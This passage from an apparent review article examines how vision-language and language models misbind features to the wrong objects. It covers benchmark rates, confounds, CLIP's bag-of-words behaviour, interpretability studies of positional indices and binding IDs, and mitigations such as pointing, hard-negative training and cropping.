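| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 77.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 78.4 |

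The first five models are open, meaning anyone can download them, and they misbound on an average of 19.84% of questions. The last two are commercial and averaged 7.55%. Without LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the open average falls to about 16%.

Out-of-set answers range only from 7% to 10% across models, while misbindings range from 6% to 34%. Better models seem to have improved mainly at keeping track of which object has which colour, rather than at avoiding colours that aren't there. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) also found little connection between the two kinds of problem. Across 200 images, a model's accuracy on questions about colours, positions, counts and parts had almost no correlation (about −0.05) with how often LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about which objects were present. However, each image had only a few questions,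 so the test could have missed a weak link.

These rates don't show how often models misbind in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues chose rows of similar objects because they expected them to cause errors, and most photographs contain fewer similar objects. But they also removed unclear images, which real users will sometimes supply. They tested only colours, so the rates for materials, actions or medical findings could be quite different.

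### Do the wrong colours come from the neighbours?

On average, about 81% of the misbindings took their answer from an adjacent object, which Xu and colleagues see as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. The chance rate of roughly 60% is high because most of the rows are short. In a row of three, a random wrong choice is always adjacent if the target is in the middle, and half the time if it is at an end. Longer rows give lower figures:

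| Objects in the row | Rows | Objects in total | Chance that a random wrong choice is adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 391 | 1,173 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 98 | 392 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 40.0% |
| 6 | 8 | 48 | 33.3% |

Multiplying the number of objects by the chance in each line gives 782, 196, 64 and 16, a total of 1,058, or 59.7% of the 1,773 objects. The models chose neighbours about 21 percentage points more often than the 59.7% expected by chance.

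Even 59.7% may be too low, because it assumes that models make errors equally often at every position. The ends of a row are probably easier to find than the middle. If half the misbindings in rows of three concerned the middle object, rather than a third, 75% of them would be adjacent by chance alone.

The 2,488 questions that name a neighbour could also raise the observed figure, if models simply repeat the colour in the question. (A model that confuses left and right has the opposite effect, because it picks an object two places away from the target.)

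The error rates that Xu and colleagues report for part of the benchmark limit how much the wording can explain. If every misbinding on the neighbour questions were adjacent and all other misbindings followed chance, the neighbour questions would have to supply about 62% of InternVL3's misbindings to reach its 85%. The neighbour questions and the "leftmost car" questions together supplied only about 43%, so the wording can't explain the whole excess for InternVL3. It can't for Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL-Plus either. It could for LLaVA-OneVision and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other two models are borderline. The yes-or-no questions might add to the effect if the false colour they mention usually belongs to a neighbour.

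Some models therefore probably take the wrong property from a neighbouring object more often than chance would predict, but the size of this effect is uncertain. A fairer test would use longer rows, leave out questions that name a neighbour, and compare each error with the chance rate for that position. It would also vary the gaps between objects, because objects next to each other in a row can still be far apart.

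### Descriptions and generated images

Misbinding also occurs when nobody asks about a particular object. *Revis* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-VL's description of a photograph of a ribbon-cutting ceremony. A child wore a helmet, but the model said the helmet was on an adult in a suit who was cutting the ribbon. This error led the model to wrongly suggest that the adult might have a role in safety or construction. This single example was chosen to demonstrate a method for correcting such errors, so it can't show how common they are.

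Image generators make the reverse error, giving one subject a property that the user requested for another. *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave six generators separate pictures of two to four people, a background and a long description of each person, and asked for a single scene. It then measured whether each generated person had become too similar to one of the others, after allowing for how alike the real people were. For appearance, which includes clothing, this happened to 3.4% of people with Nano Banana Pro and 4.7% with GPT-Image-1.5, but to 37.5% with the open model Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Faces were harder, and even the two best generators confused about 13% of them. Many of these faces were blends of two people rather than clean swaps. Seedream 4.5 scored close to the leaders on overall similarity to the real photograph, but it confused 36% of faces.

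### Could the models be failing to see clearly?

A model can't pair features correctly if it can't make out the objects. To test whether low resolution explained the errors, Wick blurred crowded pictures until the letters were smears a few pixels wide. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the red T at every level of blur, so the task was evidently not difficult for them because of fine detail. Weaker models may depend on fine detail more.

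In *InstaBind-Lite*, a model that had trouble recognising colours should give more out-of-set answers as well as more misbindings. LLaVA-1.5 makes more than twice as many misbindings as Qwen2.5-VL but hardly any more out-of-set answers, so trouble recognising colours is unlikely to explain the gap. Low resolution could still contribute by making it hard to tell where one object ends and the next begins.

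For three of the five open models, cropping the image to the target clearly reduced misbindings, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. Some of those misbindings may have been selection errors, in which a model looks at the wrong car but reads its colour correctly. A model's answer alone doesn't show whether it made a selection error or failed to pair features. The cropping test doesn't show this either, because cropping also makes the target fill more of the model's input and removes the need to find it.

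Some of the answers counted as misbindings could be misread colours that match another object by accident. Suppose a model misreads a colour in a row of three and is equally likely to give any of nine wrong colours. Two of the nine belong to the other objects, so there should be about two accidental matches for every seven out-of-set answers. Accidental matches would then be about 2% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, a small part of its 34% misbinding rate, and about 3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, almost half of its 5.8% rate. The estimate is rough because some questions ask for positions and common colours like black and white would match more often. But it fits the finding that cropping did not reduce Gemini's rate, and it suggests that the lowest rates in the table are the least reliable.

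### Could the models be answering from the text?

A model may also rely on language priors, which are expectations about what is usually true. To measure their effect, Chodavarapu replaced each picture with a plain grey one and asked the same three-option multiple-choice questions. The models still answered 61% to 84% of the questions about parts and wholes correctly, because the options included statements like "the pants are wearing the man", which can be rejected without a picture. A high score on such questions is therefore almost no evidence of correct binding.

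Answers to colour questions depended much more on the picture. With a grey image, the models got 34% to 56% of them right, and the real image raised that by 18 to 39 percentage points. Language priors also poorly explain errors in a row of similar objects. A model relying on a prior that cars are black would answer "black" for every car in the row, whatever colour the neighbouring cars were.

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, make the stronger claim that language priors barely contribute to false answers about attributes. They asked three small models questions like "Is the jacket leather?" when the answer was no, and measured how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" with the real image and with a blank one. The leaning with a blank image correlated only weakly with false answers, at 0.07 to 0.18, which supports their claim. The leaning with the real image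 correlated at 0.76 to 0.84, but a strong correlation there is almost guaranteed, since a model answers "yes" whenever that leaning is positive. Colour words that the models favoured without a picture did produce more false answers on average. The experiment didn't record whether the false attribute belonged to another object, so it is evidence against language priors but doesn't show that misbinding was the cause.

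### Could the scoring be at fault?

The program that reads the answers could mistakenly record misbindings that never happened. Xu and colleagues had people check 200 answers from the five open models, and the checkers agreed with the program every time. With a sample of that size, the true disagreement rate is probably below 2%, far too low to explain the open models' misbindings. The check included no answers from the two commercial models, whose misbinding rates are lower and so more sensitive to small scoring errors. About 1.4% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers were invalid, compared with almost none for the other models.

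Prompt wording is a bigger concern than the scoring program. When Chodavarapu reworded the prompt, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on colour questions rose from 56% to 73% on the same images. A misbinding rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and small differences between models may disappear when the wording changes.

### What is known about the newest models

There appears to be no published misbinding rate for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Several recent benchmarks show that models still struggle with crowded pictures, but they don't test binding separately from other abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested 21 basic visual abilities, and GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11. Counting was the weakest ability, and no model scored above 27.5% on it. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the visual puzzles and Claude Fable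 5 solved 3.5%, while people averaged 96.1%. These puzzles require a model to scan a scene or trace a path through it, so a model could fail them for reasons other than misbinding.

Counting scores also depend heavily on the type of picture. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 96% of dot arrays but only 51% of photographs containing 8 to 80 objects. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72% and 24%. The sharp drop that Campbell and colleagues found above five objects apparently no longer occurs when the best models count objects in simple pictures.

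*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), the closest recent test of binding, gave Claude Opus 4.7 scenes of up to 50 shapes. The model counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of scenes. When shown a single shape cropped from a scene, it correctly judged whether the shape belonged to a target class 95.9% of the time. But it correctly counted the shapes of that class in the full scene only 72% of the time. The paper concludes that most of these errors did not come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

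The percentages alone don't support that conclusion, because every shape in a scene is another chance to make a mistake. If the model judges each shape correctly 95.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every shape correctly in about 72% of scenes with eight shapes (0.959⁸) and about 35% of scenes with 25. Some errors would cancel out in a count, and mistakes may cluster on a few difficult shapes, so the expected accuracy is higher. Still, ordinary misreading could account for much of the gap. To check, researchers would need to record which shapes the model misjudged and whether it gave them the features of nearby shapes.

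## Why vision models misbind and what reduces it

A vision-language model could lose the link between a colour and its object at several stages. A vision encoder turns image patches into tokens, and a small network called a connector converts those tokens into a form the language model can use. The language model then has to find the right object among the tokens and read off its colour. The later stages cannot reliably recover a pairing that the encoder has lost, but a better encoder may not help if the pairing survives and the language model reads the colour from the wrong tokens.

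### Measuring how much binding information survives

The feature code (F) and object code (O) that Huang and colleagues defined, which record the features and the objects present in a scene, make it possible to measure the loss. If Z stands for the activations under study, the binding information in them is:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are in the scene before the activations Z are known, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

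Suppose a scene is equally likely to be a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle. The uncertainty about which scene it is, H(O), is then one bit. Activations that contain only the list of features are the same for both scenes, so the information they carry about which scene it is, I(O;Z), is 0. If the activations always identify the scene correctly, I(O;Z) is 1 bit. If they do so 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and I(O;Z) is about 0.53 bits.

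This measure can give a model credit for binding when it has only detected features. Suppose there are two more equally likely scenes, a green square with a yellow circle and a yellow square with a green circle. H(O) is now two bits. A plain list of colours removes one of them, because it separates the red and blue scenes from the green and yellow ones, but it contains no pairings. Huang and colleagues therefore also use a version that discounts features:

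I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

This gives 1 − 1 = 0 for the plain list of colours and 2 − 1 = 1 for activations that identify the scene completely. The 1 is the single bit that depends on pairing.

Nobody can calculate H(O|Z) directly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues estimated it with probes that predict whether each possible object is present. A probe's average error, in bits, can't be lower than the true H(O|Z), so a weak probe leads to an underestimate of the binding information. The version that discounts features can also overestimate it, because a weak feature probe leads to subtracting too little.

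They tested DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder from Meta, on images of 18 coloured shapes. The uncertainty about the objects in each image was 39.9 bits, and knowing the features reduced it by 7.0 bits. The table compares the encoder's summary token, which gathers information about the whole image, with its full set of patch tokens. The first two rows show the share of a trivial guess's error that the best probe removed.

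| | Summary token | All patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Error removed, features | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Error removed, objects | 64.4% | 96.8% |
| Binding information | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 36.8 bits (92.2%) |
| Binding information beyond features | 13.9 bits (42.4%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The summary token was about as good as the patch tokens for detecting features, so it mainly lost the pairings. The pairings it kept were also hard to read. A linear probe, which only weights and adds the activations, found 0.3 bits of information beyond the features, while a probe that could multiply pairs of activations found 12.5. Smolensky's tensor products also store pairings by multiplication.

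Vision-language models normally receive the patch tokens, so when they misbind, the right pairing is often in their input but unused. However, the probe for the patch tokens had its own attention step, which learned to pick out the patch containing the object. Language models may misbind because they fail to find that patch.

The encoder can also lose information in harder scenes. When Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in rendered scenes so that the objects hid more of each other, the share of binding information beyond features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. For this test they combined the summary token with an average of the patch tokens, so the full set of tokens may have lost less. Raising the input resolution of another encoder, CLIP, from 224 to 336 pixels across increased the share from 47.7% to 56.4% for flat coloured shapes, but only from 68.1% to 68.5% for the rendered scenes.

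### Why CLIP confuses swapped captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each compresses its whole input into a single vector. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image by cosine similarity, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Comparing single vectors is fast enough for searching large image collections, but the comparison can't use individual patches of the image.

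*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested CLIP on images with two captions each, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", only one of which was correct. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time for simple rendered shapes and 50% of the time for coloured animals, where chance is 50%.

Both vectors nevertheless contained the pairings of colour and shape. Linear probes predicted the colour of a given shape with 96% accuracy from the image vector and 100% from the text vector. Some of that accuracy doesn't require binding, since similar probes still reached 66% for images and 85% for text when Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to detect features without pairing them.

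Linear probes did far better here than on DINOv2's summary token, probably because these scenes had two objects rather than 18. As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects, the probes' accuracy fell to about 60% on the image vector but stayed above 80% on the text vector.

The likely cause is CLIP's training, in which it has to match each image to its caption among a large batch of captions for other images. Those captions rarely contain the same words in a different arrangement, so CLIP can usually find the right one from the words alone. Training therefore doesn't require the two encoders to represent "red cube" in the same way.

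If the problem is only a mismatch between the encoders, a small correction should help. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to adjust the text vectors, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the rendered shapes and from 50% to 94% on the animals. Gains on photographs were smaller, for example from 62% to 74% on captions with swapped words. The adjusted model was slightly worse at recognising single objects.

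### Is one vector enough?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no adjustment of this kind can solve the problem. They offer a proof that a space like CLIP's can't represent both the content of images and the binding of attributes. In outline:

1. The vector for an image of a car and a ball should be close to the vectors for "car" and "ball" and far from everything else. The best choice is their sum, scaled to length one.
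2. A red car is still a car, so its vector should be the car vector plus a small shift towards "red".
3. A red car with a black ball then gives car + red + ball + black. A black car with a red ball gives the same total.

The plain sum for Greg and Laura failed in the same way.

The argument depends on the second step, in which Kang and colleagues assume that "red" shifts a car and a ball in the same direction, apart from random noise. If the directions differed systematically, the totals would differ and the proof would fail.

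Models can learn such a code. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained small CLIP-like models from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects, then tested them on combinations they had never seen. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training to recognise new ones reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training went from 30% to 40%. The successful models combined features in a way that fit multiplication well but not addition.

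These models also produced single vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, so a single vector can be enough to bind the features of two objects. Kang and colleagues' proof may still hold under its stricter conditions. One of these requires two images of the same object in different colours to be closer together than images of different objects.

CLIP itself doesn't seem to have learned a general rule, and may instead have learned each familiar combination of features separately. Uselis and colleagues found that its vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. But when they trained networks to predict CLIP's image vectors from a list of each object's features, the predictions for new combinations identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. The matrix repair may also fail on new combinations. Its 95% result came from a test of binding that didn't check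 this.

Kang and colleagues propose keeping the vectors for every image patch and every word, then feeding the grid of similarities between them to a small network. This raised accuracy from 63% to 96% on one two-choice test of object colours, but only from 20% to 40% on a harder four-choice test. A search system that uses this method has to store and compare many vectors for each image instead of one. Long captions still cause difficulty.

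### How a model finds an object by its place

A vision-language model still has the patches, so it needs a way to find the ones that belong to a particular object. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how the open model Qwen2-VL-7B does this. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the missing one. It did so in three steps:

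1. In roughly layers 5 to 15, the caption's words for each object pick up that object's position in the image.
2. In layers 18 to 21, certain attention heads work out the position of the object that the caption has not mentioned. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each move information between tokens in their own way.)
3. From layer 21 onwards, other heads use that position to fetch the object's colour and shape from the image patches.

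The position works as an index, because it identifies an object without describing it, much like an object file in human vision.

To test whether the model used these indices, Assouel and colleagues changed them. Attention finds a token by comparing a query with a set of numbers called the token's key. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many images, which left mostly the effect of position. They then added that difference to the keys of one object and subtracted it from the keys of the other. When they asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the colour of the other 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions.

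The indices were weaker when objects shared features. To test whether this weakness caused errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's activations in layer 18 with an average from scenes where all the objects looked different and the missing object was in the same place.

| Grid | Objects with distinct features | Objects with shared features | Shared features, index replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
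| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half the accuracy lost when objects shared features. It supplied the correct position of the missing object, so it would correct any mistake in locating that object. About half the extra errors therefore seem to arise while the model is locating the object, before it reads the colour or shape. Psychologists distinguish selection errors from failures to pair features, and these may be selection errors.

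Assouel and colleagues studied only one model, and they don't know why shared features weaken the indices. One plausible reason is that the words "red square" partly match every red object and every square, so the model picks up a blend of several positions.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found similar indices in five models from three families. The indices came mainly from the vision encoder, and the language model added a weaker signal. Probes trained to read an object's position from the object's own patches could also read it from nearby background patches, so the encoder spreads this information beyond the object.

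When Cui and colleagues amplified the encoder's position signal in photographs, they corrected up to 55% of models' wrong answers about how objects were arranged. This shows that a weak encoder signal causes some errors, even though the language model finally picks the object. The remedy requires access to a model's activations, so people using a commercial model through its normal interface can't apply it.

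### Why similar objects interfere

Haputhanthri and colleagues looked for the cause of misbinding in how models represent objects. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B images of a single letter, using four letters and four colours, and measured how similar the model's activations were for every pair of combinations. In a compositional code, a red L should be somewhat similar to a red T, which shares its colour, and to a blue L, which shares its shape. In a conjunctive code, it should be no more similar to either of them than to a blue T.

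The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The two patterns overlap because every object is identical to itself in both. If sharing one of two features counts as a similarity of one half, a perfectly compositional model would also correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so the second figure doesn't mean that the code is partly conjunctive. The compositional pattern also fitted better in LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 against 0.46).

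Frankland, Webb and Cohen expected this kind of code to cause interference. Haputhanthri and colleagues then gave the model scenes with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape, and a third shared neither. The model attended more to the distractors that shared one of the target's features than to those that shared neither.

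Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes binding errors, but the measurement doesn't prove it. Someone looking for a green T would also look mainly at green things and Ts, since those are the objects worth checking. A stronger test would check whether the model attended to a particular look-alike on the trials where it mistakenly reported that object's features.

### Training models to point

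People can avoid interference by attending to one object at a time. Some models do something similar by writing each object's coordinates before they answer. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied this in Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point in this way. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention centred on the object it was pointing at, most closely in layer 19.

To check whether the attention determined the coordinates, they replaced the model's attention pattern for one object with its pattern for another. The coordinates tended to change to match. A small group of attention heads in layer 19, which they call search heads, accounted for most of this effect. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL, and disabling even a few of them greatly reduced its accuracy, while disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect.

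Molmo also kept track of the objects it had covered. When the researchers made it jump ahead to a later object, it continued from there and skipped those in between, but when they sent it back to an earlier object, it did not start counting again from that point.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL either to answer directly or to point first. A pointing answer gives the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn and then the final answer. There were three main tests:

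- **Search.** The training scenes contained 50 objects and at most one target. Both versions were nearly perfect on new scenes with one target, including combinations of colour and shape that had not been targets in training. Only the pointing version still did well when there were many targets, which should have made the task easier.
- **Counting shapes.** Training used scenes of up to ten objects, and the test used 11 to 15. The pointing version continued to count well, while the accuracy of the direct version fell to 0% for larger numbers.
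- **Counting in photographs.** The pointing version again coped better with larger numbers, but both versions had trouble even with ten or fewer objects.

These results don't fully support the paper's claim to have eliminated binding errors. A model that has only given answers up to ten may never answer "13", which would produce 0% without any misbinding. The search task is a better test of binding, but training the model to answer directly was enough to solve the familiar version. The clear improvement from pointing was in handling scenes unlike those in training.

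In a set of variations, the model performed best when it wrote an object's coordinates immediately before describing it. It did worse when the coordinates were replaced with dots or came after the description. The coordinates themselves therefore mattered, not just the length of the answer. After training to point, the model also attended more to the target and much less to the distractors. Xu and colleagues tried a related method that needs no training. They asked models to list every object and its colour before answering, but this helped only some of the models.

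Pointing has two main drawbacks. It makes the output longer, since a scene with 50 objects may require 50 entries before the answer. It also requires training examples, and Haputhanthri and colleagues could generate correct ones automatically only because they had drawn the scenes and knew where everything was. They consider this impractical for a wide range of tasks. Prompting can't replace the training, because the untrained model did very badly when they asked it to count by pointing. They suggest reinforcement learning as a possible alternative, since it rewards good final answers and needs no worked examples.

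### Training on near-miss answers

Another approach is to train a model on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the correct one in a single detail. If the correct answer is that a mug is to the left of a plate, "right" is a hard negative. Chodavarapu tested this on three models, using 1,996 questions about positions, colours, counts and parts. The table shows accuracy before and after training, on new questions of the same kinds and on CV-Bench, an independent test with two options per spatial question.

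| Model | Same kinds of question | Spatial questions on CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% → 51.1% | 57.6% → 60.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% → 59.8% | 62.8% → 85.9% |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2% → 52.6% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

All three models improved on the independent spatial questions, but only LLaVA-NeXT clearly improved on new questions of the kinds used in training. LLaVA-1.5 got no better at naming an object's colour (73.3% before training and 72.4% after), which is the closest of these question types to the misbindings in *InstaBind-Lite*. Training raised its overall accuracy more when Chodavarapu replaced the pictures with grey ones (from 39.2% to 44.6%) than with the original pictures, so it had probably learned more about how the questions were written than about the images.

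Training LLaVA-NeXT on spatial questions where "left" and "right" were the only correct answers also improved its performance on questions about "above" and "below", by about two thirds as much as training on all the spatial questions. But its best gain on true-or-false statements about position was only about 3 points.

The hard negatives may not have contributed much to this. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on the original kinds of question when trained on the correct answers alone, and 51.5% with the full method. Swapped captions may have helped CLIP more because its ordinary training seldom requires it to tell such captions apart.

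Training also had side effects. On a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, LLaVA-1.5 went from answering "yes" 43% of the time to 62%, when the right answer was "yes" half the time. An earlier version of the method cut LLaVA-NeXT's counting accuracy from 63.1% to 12.6%, because about 97% of the positions it scored were placeholders for the image rather than words of the answer.

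### Cropping the image

Cropping an image removes competing objects without changing the model. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model mistakenly combined shapes from neighbouring cells of a visual puzzle. It made far fewer of these errors when it received each cell as a separate image. In Xu and colleagues' tests, cropping clearly helped some models but not others.

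When an image is cropped and enlarged, the choice of crop matters more than the enlargement. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about the attributes of objects and reports 70.4% accuracy without cropping, 71.4% with a random crop and 68.7% with a centre crop. Choosing the crop with a score that indicates where the useful evidence lies raised accuracy to 85.2%. Some of that gain may come from seeing the object in more detail rather than from better binding.

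Xu and colleagues cropped images using the known location of each target. A system in ordinary use has to find the target itself, and a poor crop can give worse results than no crop. *CropVLM* (2025) describes a small network that learned to draw tight boxes around the relevant part of an image, mostly for questions about text in pictures. With one vision-language model, these crops gave worse results than the whole image. A version trained by reinforcement learning drew larger boxes, which are more likely to include the target but also include more of its surroundings. In an example from *Look Where It Matters* (2026), a crop contained the right phone, but the model still got its colour wrong because of what was around it.

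A very tight crop removes the surroundings that some questions depend on. In *Look Where It Counts*, cropping to the exact objects gave 72.4% accuracy on questions about relative position, compared with 80.3% for the automatically chosen crop. Cropping also can't correct a mistake in choosing the target.

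## How language models link names to facts in a text

The vision-language model that Assouel and colleagues studied identifies an object by its place in the image. Language models do something similar with the order of facts in a text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, use the example "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". If the next sentence is "What does Ann love?", a model gets to "ale" in roughly four steps:

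1. As the model reads the text, the activations at each food pick up information about the name before it. The activations at "ale" then contain the word itself, something about Ann, and a label that marks this as the first pair.
2. When the model reads "Ann" in the question, the activations there pick up a matching label.
3. The label moves to the last token of the question, where the model has to produce its answer.
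4. Attention at the last token finds the food with the matching label and brings back "ale".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the third step by blocking it in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google that answers 98% of questions correctly in a similar task about objects in boxes. In layers 11 to 16, they stopped the last token from drawing on the object named in the question, and accuracy fell to 37%. When they also blocked the token right after that object, accuracy fell to 8%.

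If the label in the question matches the wrong food, the result is a misbinding. What the label consists of therefore matters, and researchers have revised their account of it several times since 2023.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt called the label a binding ID. In their passages about people and countries, the model gives the first person and the first country one ID, and the second person and country another. To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country with Alice's ID. They proposed that the ID is a vector and that the model simply adds it to the rest of the activations:

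activations at "France" = vector for France + vector for "first pair"

Plain addition failed for Greg and Laura because all four vectors went into a single total. It can work in a transformer, which keeps separate activations for each token.

To test the idea, they needed to change the ID without changing the country. They averaged the activations of first-place and second-place countries separately over 500 passages, then subtracted the first-place average from the second-place average. Information about particular countries cancelled out, leaving the difference between the two IDs. They then added this difference to the first country in a new passage and subtracted it from the second, which should make the model link each country to the other person. They did the same for people. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta, still gave the answer in the passage.

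| Change to the binding IDs | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave each person the other's country. Swapping both sets of IDs made them match again, and accuracy recovered.

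The IDs also worked across tasks. In passages with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 33% for guessing. With IDs from a task about biographies, it was only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

When Feng and Steinhardt made two binding IDs more alike, accuracy fell towards 50% because the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. Smolensky's tensor products have the same weakness when two roles have similar vectors.

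### The label records order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes one ID from another. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the representations of the boxes were arranged along a single direction in the order in which the text mentioned them.

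They then took the activations for Box Z in the question and shifted them along this direction in equal steps. With no shift, the model's answer was that Box Z contained the coffee. The answer changed to the stone after one step and the map after two. It was still the map after three steps, and the next three steps gave the string, the watch and the meat. The map appeared twice and the coat never appeared because the direction is continuous. Each place in the order covers a range along it, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

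This seems to conflict with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results, that the model's answers barely changed when they moved the activations of people and countries to different places in the text. The two findings are consistent if the model records the order in the activations as it processes the text and later uses that record, wherever the activations are.

### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how the label in the question leads to the right word, through a process called a lookback. The model makes two copies of the label. One copy, the address, sits next to information the model may need later, such as the word "ale". The other, the pointer, sits at the end of the question. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information stored there, called the payload. This arrangement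 suits a system that reads from left to right, because it can't determine in advance which fact a question will ask about.

They tested this on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the right answer was coffee. A second story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so that the right answer was tea, which came first. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first:

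- After layer 56, the copy changed the answer from coffee to tea. By then the last token held the payload, so the copy carried the word itself.
- Between layers 34 and 52, the copy changed the answer from coffee to **beer**, which was not the right answer in either story.

Beer was the first drink in the original story. In these layers, the last token evidently held a pointer to the first drink rather than the name of any drink, and the model used that pointer to retrieve the first drink from the story it was processing. The result was the same in all 80 stories tested.

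The experiment deliberately causes a misbinding, since a pointer to the wrong place makes the model retrieve the other character's drink. But each story had only two characters, and Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how often pointers go wrong without interference.

### Three ways to find the same fact

With two or three pairs, order is enough to explain the answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried longer lists, up to 20 groups of linked words, and found that models combine three mechanisms:

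- The **positional** mechanism finds a group by its place in the order. Ann is in the first group, so the model fetches the food in the first group.
- The **lexical** mechanism uses the word in the question. The model fetches the food whose activations contain "Ann".
- The **reflexive** mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer word and leads back to it.

The reflexive mechanism helps answer questions like "Who loves pie?", where the answer appears before "pie" in the text. A transformer can only draw on earlier tokens, so the activations at "Pete" can't contain "pie", and a search for a name marked "pie" would find nothing. But when the model reads "pie", it can store a pointer back to "Pete" there. The "pie" in the question then picks up the pointer, and the last token follows it to "Pete". For answers that come last in their group, as in "What does Ann love?", the model mainly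 supplements position with the lexical mechanism.

In ordinary text all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so watching the model answer questions can't separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts in which they lead to different words:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
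| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

They copied the activations at the last token from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. The new answer reveals what the activations contained:

- "Jam" means that they contained a position. Ann is in group 2 of the second text, and group 2 of the original has jam.
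- "Ale" means that they contained the name Ann, who loves ale in the original.
- "Pie" means that they contained a pointer to "pie".
- "Tea" means that the copy had no effect.

The third result might also occur if the activations already contained the finished answer, "pie", rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. If the copied activations contained a finished answer, the model should have said "cod". It didn't, presumably because the original text had no "cod" for a pointer to lead to. When the researchers copied the activations one layer later, the model did say "cod", so it could give an answer that wasn't in the text.

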